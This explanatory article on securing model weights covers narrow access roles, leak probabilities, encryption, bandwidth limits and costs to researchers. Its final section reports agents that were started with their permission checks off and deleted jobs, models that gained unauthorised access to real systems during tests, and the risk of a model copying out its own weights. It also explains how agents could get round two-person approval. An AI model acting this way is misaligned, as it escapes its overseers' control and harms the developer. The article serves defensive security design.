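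Cutting a role's access from 40 checkpoints to one reduces its reach by 97.5 percent, but this figure overstates the gain if the remaining model is the newest. Suppose the newest model is worth 100 to a thief, last year's is worth 20, and a thief who has the newest has no use for the others. A role that can read all 40 and a role that can read only the newest both expose a value of 100, while a role that can read only last year's model exposes 20. The expected-loss formula therefore uses the value of the data within reach rather than its size.

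The developer gains more from removing access to the newest model from identities that don't need it. If 30 programs can read the whole bucket and only three need the newest model, removing the other 27 programs' access to that model cuts the number of credentials that can read it by 90%, although a thief who stole one of the remaining three could do as much damage as before.

### What narrower permissions can still reduce

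Few programs need to read a long history of checkpoints. A training program only needs to write new checkpoints and, if it crashes, read the latest one to resume. A program that tests a model only needs to read that model. A researcher comparing 40 checkpoints does need to read all of them, but perhaps for a week rather than a year.

**Identities per model.** Nevo used a simple calculation to argue for fewer people with access. Suppose a chief executive is 98 percent sure of each employee with full read access. The chance that none of 50 such employees leaks the weights is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. The same sum for other numbers gives:

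| Employees with full read access | Chance that at least one leaks the weights |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 10% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 300 | 99.8% |

The 2 percent is a guess about trust, not a measured rate, and Nevo didn't say what period it covers. The calculation also assumes that employees act independently. Still, it shows why reducing the number of people with access is a weak remedy on its own. Cutting that number from 300 to 50 would be a major upheaval, and under these assumptions a leak would still be more likely than not.

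Nevo's answer was to let more people use the weights without being able to read them. This already works for the public, who can send questions to a model but cannot download it. An incident at Anthropic in April 2026 shows how the two kinds of access differ. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, for about two weeks they could use models including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. They took no weights. They could have asked the model harmful questions, but only until Anthropic cut off their access, whereas a stolen copy of the weights would have worked indefinitely.

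A machine that runs a model can receive the exact name of the file it needs, so it doesn't need permission to list the bucket's contents. Removing that permission takes little work but gives only weak protection, because names such as "model-a-final" are easy to guess and may also appear in code or messages.

The backup program has to copy every model, but it doesn't need to decrypt them. If the developer encrypts each model with a separate key before storing it, the program can copy the encrypted files without access to any of the keys. A thief with the program's credential would then get 40 TB of unreadable data.

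The machines that run the model have to decrypt its weights, but a developer can ensure that their credentials alone are not enough to do so. In confidential computing, a protected part of the hardware holds the key and runs only approved code, which decrypts the weights and outputs only the model's answers. The service as a whole still has to read one model, but a thief who uses a machine's stolen credential elsewhere gets only the encrypted files. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported the method, though RAND said in mid-2024 that it was not ready for production and that the versions then available for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks.

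A machine that runs a model loads the weights from storage when it starts and then keeps them in memory. Its role could therefore allow reads only for ten minutes at start-up. On most days, a thief who stole the credential would then get nothing from storage, although one who controlled the machine might still copy the weights from memory.

A thief using a person's one-hour login could copy a 1 TB model in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and could copy 4.5 TB before the login expired. If the company caps outgoing traffic at 100 megabits per second, the thief can copy only 45 GB in an hour and needs about 22 hours for the whole model. Anthropic uses both hourly logins and bandwidth limits, and this example suggests that the logins would do little to protect weights without the limits.

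Two-person approval has a similar gap, because a thief who controls an employee's computer can wait until a colleague approves that employee's request and then use the same access.

### The cost to researchers

Nevo called deciding how many people to give access "a very painful tradeoff". Model developers, infrastructure engineers and researchers who study how models work internally all have reasons to use the weights. RAND acknowledges that much of the popular software for debugging and studying models gives users full access, so a company that adopted level 3 would have to replace or adapt it.

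Limits on outgoing data slow even simple tasks. Nevo mentioned a rate of 100 bits a second, roughly as much as a person can take in. At that rate, a chart saved as a 1-megabyte image would take 22 hours to leave the server. The 2 kilobytes of numbers behind it would take less than three minutes, and the researcher could draw the chart on another computer. A company can avoid much of the delay only if engineers first build tools that send numbers instead of pictures. Some employees of AI companies complained to Nevo's team about having to work only through approved code, and the output limit is partly meant to give them more freedom.

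Research that needs to read large parts of the weights freely could move to an isolated room, where people can run any code but cannot take the data out. RAND calls this promising but expensive and hard to expand. It also depends on searching people for hidden devices.

Approvals take time too. If 300 researchers each make two requests a week, and each request takes ten minutes of combined work for the researcher and the approver, the total is 100 hours a week. That is about two and a half full-time jobs, not counting the time researchers spend waiting. Giving most researchers a tool that never needs the weights would remove most of the requests.

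Whether these costs are worthwhile depends on the value of the model. If restrictions cost a company $5 million a year and a stolen model would cause $1 billion of harm, they break even if they cut the yearly chance of theft by half a percentage point. But much of that harm could fall on people outside the company, for instance if a criminal used the model for cyberattacks. A company that counts only its own losses may therefore choose looser permissions than the public would want.

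### Agents with an employee's access

An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files. An agent working under an employee's login can reach whatever the employee can. If a researcher who can read all 40 checkpoints starts ten agents under the same login, the number of people with access stays the same, but ten more programs can read 40 TB. Any of them might misunderstand an instruction or follow one that an outsider has hidden in a web page.

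In its August 2026 report, Anthropic described a case in which agents had too much freedom. As ai.rud.is recounts it, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions made the agent start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's automated monitoring did not cover the employee's AI use or the agents, so the company learned of the problem from the missing jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

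The published account does not describe the agents' permissions or any access to weights. But the identity the agent used must have been able to delete jobs that the agent had no reason to touch. A role limited to the agent's own jobs would have prevented the mistake even with the agent's own checks turned off, because the computers would have rejected the request. Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their checks. Its monitoring still does not cover all use of its sensitive systems.

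Agents may also use access that nobody meant them to have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, reported in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A mistake in another company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic had removed the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use, but they are a good reason not to assume that an agent will leave an excess permission unused.

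Anthropic assesses the risk that a model might copy its own weights to computers outside the company's control. Anthropic considers this unlikely to succeed with its current models, while thezvi doubts that the company could reliably stop future ones. Most agents don't need to read the weights of the model they run on, because another service runs the model and sends them its output. Withholding that permission has little downside, and an agent would then have to find another way to get the weights before it could copy them.

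Two-person approval is less useful if agents can act for both people. An agent under one employee's login could request access, and an agent under another's could approve it. Anthropic's 2024 plan to require confirmation on a hardware device would make this harder if a person has to press a button. But once a person confirms the request, any agent under the same login may be able to use the access until it expires.

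A developer can avoid this by giving each agent its own identity, with a role that fits its task. For example, an agent that restarts failed training jobs needs permission to start a job and the name of the latest checkpoint. The job reads the weights under its own role, so the agent doesn't need access to them. But if the agent can choose what code the job runs, it can have the job copy the weights somewhere else, so the developer also has to restrict the agent to starting approved programs.
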